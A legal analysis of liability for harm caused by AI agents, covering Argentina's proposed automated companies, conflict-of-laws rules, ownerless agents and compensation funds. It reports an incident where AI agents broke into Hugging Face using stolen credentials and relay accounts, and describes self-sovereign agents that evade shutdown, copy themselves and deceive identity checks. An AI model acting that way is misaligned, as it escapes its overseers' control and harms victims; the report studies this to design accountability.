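| Loss of limited liability | Misuse of the company (art. 3) | Post vacant for over 30 days (art. 21); hidden owners (arts. 25 and 27) |

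### The debate in Congress

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the government's bill, presented it to a Senate committee in June with the head of the company regulator (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). On 24 June he said there was "no reason to think" that companies without humans would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). That argument has been harder to make since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face some weeks later.

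*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that critics raised concerns about liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs. The bill's identification rules partly address money laundering, at least for DAOs. They don't address liability, because identifying a company's owners does not make them liable.

The committee took up the bill again in August. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) calls the automated company one of the most disputed parts of the bill and describes a clash between Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, and Nissen, a former head of the company regulator. Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-president, warned that nobody would answer for harm, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). This misdescribes the bill, which makes the company liable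 and sometimes its representative too, but victims would collect little or nothing from a company with no money.

On 19 August Bullrich announced a retreat from the original bill. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), she wanted to make responsibility for automated companies "much more rock-solid". The news report implies that the original bill had no human role, which overlooks article 260. Bullrich suggested changing the management rules so that the managing body would include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems.

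She also spoke of "physical" people being responsible, so it is unclear whether a company could fill the new post. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that either a human or a legal person could fill it. If so, the supervisor could be another company with no money, perhaps even another automated one, unless the final wording rules this out. Requiring the supervisor to be insured would help victims more than requiring it to be competent.

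iProfesional did not expect a vote of the full Senate before the second week of September. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. If the government's bill passes as drafted, it will take effect 180 days after publication.

### Which country's liability law applies

Suppose the trading company in the invented accident is an Argentine automated company and its victims live in Germany. EU courts use the Rome II regulation to choose which law governs liability outside contract. Under Article 4, they apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences follow. If both parties are habitually resident in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can depart from these rules when the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

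German law would therefore govern the claim of the private person whose files were on a laptop in Berlin. Article 14 of the Argentine bill would not help them, because German law would decide whether the company is liable only if it was careless and whether data counts as property. Suing in Buenos Aires would not help the victims either, since Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code also normally applies the law of the place where the damage occurs. An Argentine company could therefore owe more to a victim in Argentina than to one in Germany for the same break-in.

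Foreign courts might not apply the limit on the representative's liability either. Rome II leaves company law to decide whether members and officers are liable for the company's debts merely because of their position. But a representative who personally and negligently causes harm commits their own wrong, and a German court would probably judge that wrong under German law, whatever article 257 provides.

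How much the wholesaler can recover may depend on where its damage occurred. Suppose it is based in Cologne but rents its servers in Paris. It would probably recover nothing for its lost profit if the damage occurred in Germany, but might have a claim for the whole 300,000 euros if it occurred in France. In the *Lazar* case of 2015, a woman had died in a road accident in Italy, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the losses of her relatives living in Romania were indirect consequences, so Italian law applied. By analogy, the place where the ordering system stopped might matter more than the place where the wholesaler suffered the loss. But the relatives in *Lazar* were claiming for an injury to someone else, and a German judge could treat the lost orders in Cologne as the direct damage, or find a closer connection with Germany.

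Article 5 has separate rules for defective-product claims, so it matters for claims against the developer. The court applies the law of the first of these countries in which the product was marketed: the victim's home country, the country where the buyer acquired the product, or the country where the damage occurred. The developer can have its own country's law applied instead if it could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would reach that country's market.

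A developer that sells its agent online across Europe would find it hard to use that exception. The case is harder if the agent is sold only in Argentina, because the Berlin victim never bought it and a court would have to decide whether the trading company's purchase in Argentina counts. If it does, Argentine law would govern the claim, and the victim could not use the EU's new rules on proving a defect.

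Japan reaches similar results by statute. Its courts apply the law of the place where the harmful result occurred. If a result there was not ordinarily foreseeable, they apply the law of the place where the defendant acted. An Argentine company might invoke this exception if it had never dealt with Japan, but an agent that can reach any computer on the internet can foreseeably do harm in any country. Even when foreign law governs, a Japanese court will not award more than Japanese law allows.

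In the United States, each state has its own rules for choosing which law applies. Some apply the law of the place of injury almost automatically, while most look for the state with the strongest connection to the dispute. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a car driven by a New Yorker crashed in Ontario, where the law barred passengers from suing their drivers. New York's highest court let the injured passenger sue under New York law because both people lived in New York and the trip had started there. If an Argentine company's AI agent damages a Texan's computer in Texas, both methods would normally lead to Texas law.

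American victims may have more trouble getting a court to hear the case. Under the US constitution, a court can generally hear a claim against a foreign defendant only if the defendant deliberately directed some activity at the state where the victim sues. A company could argue that it told its agent to buy stock, and that the agent chose a computer in Texas on its own. A court could reject this defence if it attributed the agent's choices to the company, so whether the case goes to trial may depend on attribution.

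### Whether other countries accept the company

Foreign courts apply a separate rule to decide whether to recognize the company and its owners' limited liability. In most countries in this comparison, recognition depends on the law of the place of incorporation, so courts in England, the United States and Japan recognize a company that exists under Argentine law.

In the United States, the law of the place of incorporation normally decides whether members owe the company's debts. A foreign company that does regular business in a state usually has to register there. If it doesn't, it typically loses the right to sue in that state's courts, but its members keep their limited liability. The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah that deny personhood to AI would not obviously change this, because the legal person is the company, not its software.

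Japan recognises foreign companies automatically but has a rule against avoiding its company law. A foreign company may not do continuous business in Japan if it has its head office there or exists mainly to do business there. Anyone who breaks this rule on the company's behalf is liable together with the company, but only to the people they dealt with, such as a supplier, and not to the victim of a break-in. The rule also depends on some person having carried out the transactions, which may not be the case when an AI agent placed every order. A DAO counts as a foreign company only if it is similar enough to a Japanese one.

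For companies from outside the EU, German courts look to the real seat, meaning the place where managers turn basic decisions into daily business. They gave up this approach for EU companies after the *Überseering* case of 2002, in which the EU's Court of Justice required Germany to recognise a Dutch company that had moved its management there. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a Swiss share company managed from Germany was not a share company under German law. It treated the company as a partnership, which can sue and be sued but whose partners are personally liable for its debts.

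A company with one member cannot be a partnership, so German courts treat the member as a sole trader. A Munich appeal court took this approach to a British company in 2021, after Brexit had removed the protection of EU law. Two people in Munich who register an automated company in Argentina and manage it from home could therefore lose the limited liability they sought.

The rule largely does not apply to US companies, because a 1954 treaty obliges Germany to recognise them. Argentina does not appear to have a comparable treaty with Germany. A German court might therefore recognise a Wyoming company managed by software but reject an Argentine one that works the same way. Argentina would have difficulty objecting, since its own 1972 law applies local formation rules to foreign companies that have their seat or main business there.

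The real seat is hard to locate when an AI agent manages the company. The servers' location is a poor guide, because the agent can move to another data center within minutes and its managers may not know which one it is using. Better candidates are the places where humans can change the agent's instructions or shut it down. SIMOSO's compliance officer would strengthen the case for a seat in Argentina, at least if the officer actually supervised the system. A DAO's representative who only signs documents would be weaker evidence. If nobody makes decisions outside the software, a court may have to use the place of registration.

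### If there are no members to hold liable

Refusing recognition helps victims when the company has solvent members. Suppose the Argentine company is run from Munich, was careless and has only 5,000 euros. Suppose also that the developer is not liable, and that German law allows the private person's claim for 20,000 euros but not the wholesaler's claim. If Germany recognises the company, the private person gets 5,000 euros. If it does not, they can also claim the remaining 15,000 euros from the members.

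Neither Argentine bill is meant to create companies without members. The government's bill defines a company as formed by one or more persons, and DAO members must be identifiable. But one single-member company can own another, so there may be several companies between a company and the nearest human. The special grounds for dissolving a DAO also omit the loss of its last member, although the general rules on dissolution might cover it. Something like the memberless company that Bayern describes could therefore arise by accident, for instance if its sole member were a company that dissolved.

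If a German court refused to recognise such a company, there would be no partners or sole trader to hold liable instead. German law sometimes makes people personally liable when they act for a company that does not yet legally exist, but only for the contracts they make, not for accidents. The founder and the human representative would be liable only for their own fault. If both had been careful, the private person could recover at most the company's 5,000 euros.

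Even that money could become harder to reach if a court denied the company's existence, because the court would have to decide who else owned it. It might decide that the founder's transfer had failed and the money still belonged to the founder, or it might have to search for some other owner. The private person would do better if the court accepted the company as a defendant and let them collect what it had. A German judge who cares about victims therefore has good reason to refuse recognition when the company has members with money, but almost none when it has no members.

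## AI agents with no identifiable owner

A company with no members at least has a name, an address for court papers and perhaps some money. An AI agent that belongs to no company may have none of these. Its deployer may be hiding, dead, or a company that has since dissolved. The agent that Leibo and colleagues describe, which pays for its own servers, could outlast everyone who helped to launch it. A victim may be able to track down a deployer who is hiding, but in the other cases there may be no owner left to find.

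### Hugging Face's unknown attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had broken into the company's systems. The company did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on a freely available one. The attacker remained publicly unidentified until 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

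The agents therefore had a solvent owner, OpenAI. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* calls them rogue but not "sovereign", because their weights never left OpenAI's computers, which someone could always have switched off. But the attack shows how hard it can be to trace an agent. The agents worked through many short-lived computing environments and used four accounts on other companies' services, one of them as a relay. Anyone tracing the traffic might have reached an innocent account holder first. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity and the company came forward, which a criminal running a free model on rented machines would not have done.

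### Are there agents without owners?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for its own operation, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt, all without human help. The paper concluded in April 2026 that no agent fully met this definition, citing among other evidence the best agents' 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test using real freelance projects. That result dates from 2025, and Hyperdimensional suggests that today's leading AI systems may already have the necessary abilities.

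However, an AI agent that does good work may not get paid for it. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a samiopenlife blog post written in the name of an AI agent, reports costs of $2,370 and income of $50. Platforms suspended the agent's account, rejected its bids or had no work to offer. One self-published diary is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent may need access to ordinary services more than extra ability.

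Partly independent agents already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents on Spore.fun, a blockchain project launched in 2024, that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to cover their costs and create successors. Some such agents run on hardware that hides their secret keys even from the deployer. The paper also describes how an agent could become ownerless through neglect, when its deployer dies or loses the keys, or when a DAO's members lose interest. Its payments would continue, so nobody outside would notice. Some people may also make agents ownerless on purpose. *Hyperdimensional* describes meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents.

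No court appears to have dealt with harm by a truly ownerless agent by early December 2026. Hidden deployers are the more immediate problem.

### Finding a deployer, or several

Courts can help claimants pursue people they cannot name. American claimants can sue a "John Doe" and demand records from third parties. Since *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973), English courts have been able to order a company innocently involved in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. A cloud company's billing records might therefore identify the deployer, unless the deployer paid in cryptocurrency under a false name. The search could easily cost more than the 20,000 euros that the private person in the hypothetical accident lost.

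If a group runs the agent, an injured person may need to find only one member to sue. Two Californian rulings concerned decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) that had never registered as companies. In one of them, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of a cryptocurrency lending service had lost about 1.7 million dollars after a thief obtained a developer's secret keys, and they argued that the service had been careless about security. A federal court in San Diego allowed them to pursue holders of the DAO's voting tokens as personally liable partners, because the holders could allegedly govern the business and share its profits.

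In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms under securities law. A San Francisco judge let the claims proceed against the DAO and three of the firms, which had allegedly taken part in running it. He dismissed the claim against the fourth because the investor had not alleged enough involvement. Both courts assumed the claimants' allegations were true, so neither ruling finally decided that anyone was a partner.

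People who fund an AI agent together, vote on its strategy and divide its earnings could be partners on the same reasoning, even if they never meant to be. German courts might agree, given how they treated the Swiss company run from Germany. But partnership law does not help a claimant when a single deployer has vanished or when the agent keeps everything it earns.

### Death and dissolution

A dead deployer's estate can still owe compensation for harm an agent causes. Under an English statute of 1934, the estate can be liable even for harm that happens after the death, if the deployer's earlier carelessness caused it. Such carelessness might include leaving an agent with broad access and no way to stop it. In France and Germany, heirs generally inherit debts along with property, though they can refuse the inheritance or limit what they owe to its value.

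When someone dies without heirs, the state usually takes what remains after creditors' claims are paid. Japan's Civil Code, unusually, makes an estate with no known heirs a legal person, and a court appoints someone to pay the creditors from it. Such an estate comes close to the ownerless legal person with its own money that some writers want for AI agents, but it exists to settle the dead person's affairs rather than to keep trading.

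A dissolved English company's property passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. The Crown does not take on the company's debts generally and can refuse the property. Someone with a claim can ask a court to restore the company to the register, normally within six years, and the Crown must then return the property or its value. If the company had nothing left, there is little point in restoring it.

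### Abandoned property

American law generally lets people abandon movable property, which then belongs to the next person who takes it intending to keep it. English law is less clear about whether an owner can give up ownership by abandoning property. The German and Japanese codes allow it, and the next taker becomes the owner, but their rules cover only physical objects, so they could settle who owns an abandoned server but not who owns the agent running on it.

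*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes rules for finding new owners for untraceable AI. If the software ran on a server that only one person used, that person would own it. If it ran in the cloud, the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody would become the owner. If an agent was not worth the trouble of capturing, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

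Fagan is mainly concerned that ownerless agents would escape tax and undercut businesses that pay it. The proposal is less useful for compensating people the agent has harmed. Few people would want to capture a dangerous agent if they had to pay for its past accidents, but if they didn't have to, its earlier victims would gain nothing from the capture. A rule that rewards whoever breaks in first could also encourage people to steal agents that do have owners but whose owners are hard to identify.

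English animal law has a better rule. Under the Animals Act 1971, someone who abandons an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes its keeper. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI agents, so that deployers could not escape liability by deleting their keys. The legislature would need to specify what happens when the last keeper dies, since an estate cannot stay open for as long as an agent might run.

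### What the developer still owes

The developer may remain liable even if nobody can find the deployer. Under the new EU rules, a private person can claim for a defect without knowing who was using the agent. But the claimant must know which model or agent caused the harm, and even Hugging Face, which has its own security team, could not tell at first. The exemption for non-commercial open-source software may also leave nobody to claim from.

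The EU directive also limits liability by time, generally ending a manufacturer's liability ten years after the product went on the market or was last substantially modified. An agent that keeps running after its owner is gone could still be running when its developer's liability ends. If the agent modified itself, a court would have to decide whether the developer was responsible for the change.

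### Collars for dogs and companies for wolves

Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues address these gaps in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). Their scheme compares AI agents to dogs, with the Pomeranian at one end and the wolf, which is dangerous and has no owner, at the other.

An agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar", an identifier showing what it can do and who is responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable owner could become a company. To use the open network, that company would need assets or insurance to pay for harm. Boddy and colleagues expect that some such agents would choose to incorporate to get access to the network.

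Werbach writes in *Agents, Inc* that before the law can work for AI agents, it needs, among other things, to identify the responsible party and ensure that funds are available. The collar would address the first need and the insurance the second. Requiring funds also partly answers a question that Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) attributes to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asked what anyone could do to an AI agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

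Unlike most proposals for AI personhood, this one does not let a deployer shift blame to the agent, as long as the agent really has no owner. The difficulty is getting dangerous agents to comply.

**Enforcement.** The Charter of the Forest of 1217, from which the paper takes its name, required that dogs in some royal forests have claws cut from a forefoot so they could not chase deer. Officials inspected the dogs every three years and fined the owner of an untreated dog three shillings. The internet has no equivalent officials. Cloud companies, model providers and payment services could refuse agents without credentials, but this would work only if all of them did so in every major country.

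Stolen credentials, like those OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, would defeat many of these checks. An agent could also pretend to have an owner. Hu and Fangting imagine one that hires people to pass identity checks for it, then names its own wallet as a human heir. Under Boddy and colleagues' scheme, such an agent might pass as a "dog" and avoid the insurance required of "wolves", unless the law required insurance for both.

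Services would also need a way to tell agents from people. *Hyperdimensional* argues that this requires identifiers for human users as well, but supports preserving anonymous speech. It predicts that the public would distrust a federal scheme and suggests that a new company or non-profit might run one instead. Technical work has started. The US standards agency made agent identity a priority in February 2026, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of experiments with AI agents.

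**Registration.** Hyperdimensional argues that banning all self-sovereign agents would push them into crime, whereas legal access would give them a reason to behave. The failed accounts in the samiopenlife diary suggest that access could be valuable, but if registration required insurance, the premium could exceed that value. Suppose access is worth 10,000 euros a year to each of two agents, and each year one has a 1% chance and the other a 5% chance of an accident costing 500,000 euros. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge at least 5,000 euros for the safer agent and 25,000 for the other, so only the safer agent would gain by registering. If the insurer could not tell them apart and charged each 15,000 euros, neither agent would gain.

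**Insurance.** An insurer would also need to know what it was covering. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI agents can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent often combines several models. If a policy covered every copy, the insurer could not predict its losses. If it covered only one, the agent could keep its money in that copy and let uninsured copies take the risks, much as a company can run risks through a subsidiary with too little money to pay claims. Insurers normally ask the policyholder about testing and supervision, but here the policyholder would be the agent itself. Few insurers would sell this cover without strict limits on copying and self-modification, and many agents might prefer to stay outside the system.

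### A compensation fund

A compensation fund could pay victims whether or not anyone had registered the agent. The EU's expert group suggested in 2019 that funds might cover harm from unidentified or uninsured technology. The fund would be an ordinary legal person, and the agent would remain an object.

Every EU country already has a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. Motor insurers typically finance it, so careful drivers pay through their premiums. The body must cover at least 1.3 million euros of property damage per accident, the same minimum as compulsory insurance. But if the driver is unidentified, countries may exclude property damage unless someone was also seriously injured, because people could otherwise damage their own cars and blame a stranger who drove away. Japan's government scheme covers only death and injury, with a limit of 30 million yen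 for a death.

False claims would be a serious problem for a fund that compensates victims of unidentified AI agents. AI agents mostly damage data and businesses, so someone could delete their own files and blame an unknown agent. The fund would have to demand good evidence, which victims may struggle to provide. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which most people could not do with a laptop.

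The international oil spill funds are a closer model. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea contribute in proportion to the amount. Compensation for one spill, including the shipowner's share, is capped at 203 million special drawing rights (roughly 280 million dollars), or 750 million (about a billion dollars) in countries that have joined a supplementary fund. The main fund can pay even when nobody knows which ship was responsible, as long as the oil came from a ship. It treated the tar that washed up on Israel's coast in 2021 as a "mystery spill" of this kind. It also compensates some pure economic loss, such as a fisherman's lost income.

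An AI fund could similarly collect a levy from developers and cloud companies. A levy of 0.1% on 100 billion euros of revenue would raise 100 million euros a year, enough to cover 312 accidents like the hypothetical one. The fund could take over the victims' claims and run a single search for the deployer, which makes more sense than 300 victims each paying for their own.

The main weakness of a compensation fund financed by a flat levy is that careful and careless developers pay at the same rate. Charging more to developers whose models repeatedly caused harm would help, where investigators could identify the model. A single defect could also lead to enough claims to exhaust the fund. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, only 171.5 million euros were available for much larger losses, and the international oil pollution fund at first paid 15% of each accepted claim.

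### The invented accident without the trading company

Suppose the purchasing agent has no owner, holds 50,000 euros in its own wallet and runs on free software written by volunteers. Under existing law there is nobody to sue, and both victims probably recover nothing, even though the money exists. Even if a court wanted to proceed against the wallet itself, as it can against an arrested ship, it would need the wallet's private key to take the money.

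If the agent had incorporated under Boddy and colleagues' scheme with those 50,000 euros as its only security, the private person could get 3,125 euros and the wholesaler 46,875. Insurance covering 320,000 euros would pay both in full. Either outcome would first require a rule making the new company liable for what its agent does.

A fund modelled on the rules for unidentified drivers could refuse both claims, since nobody was injured. One modelled on the oil funds could pay all 320,000 euros, if it accepted the claim for the wholesaler's lost profit. If a widespread defect forced the fund to pay only 15% of each claim, as happened after the *Prestige* oil spill, the private person would get 3,000 euros and the wholesaler 45,000.
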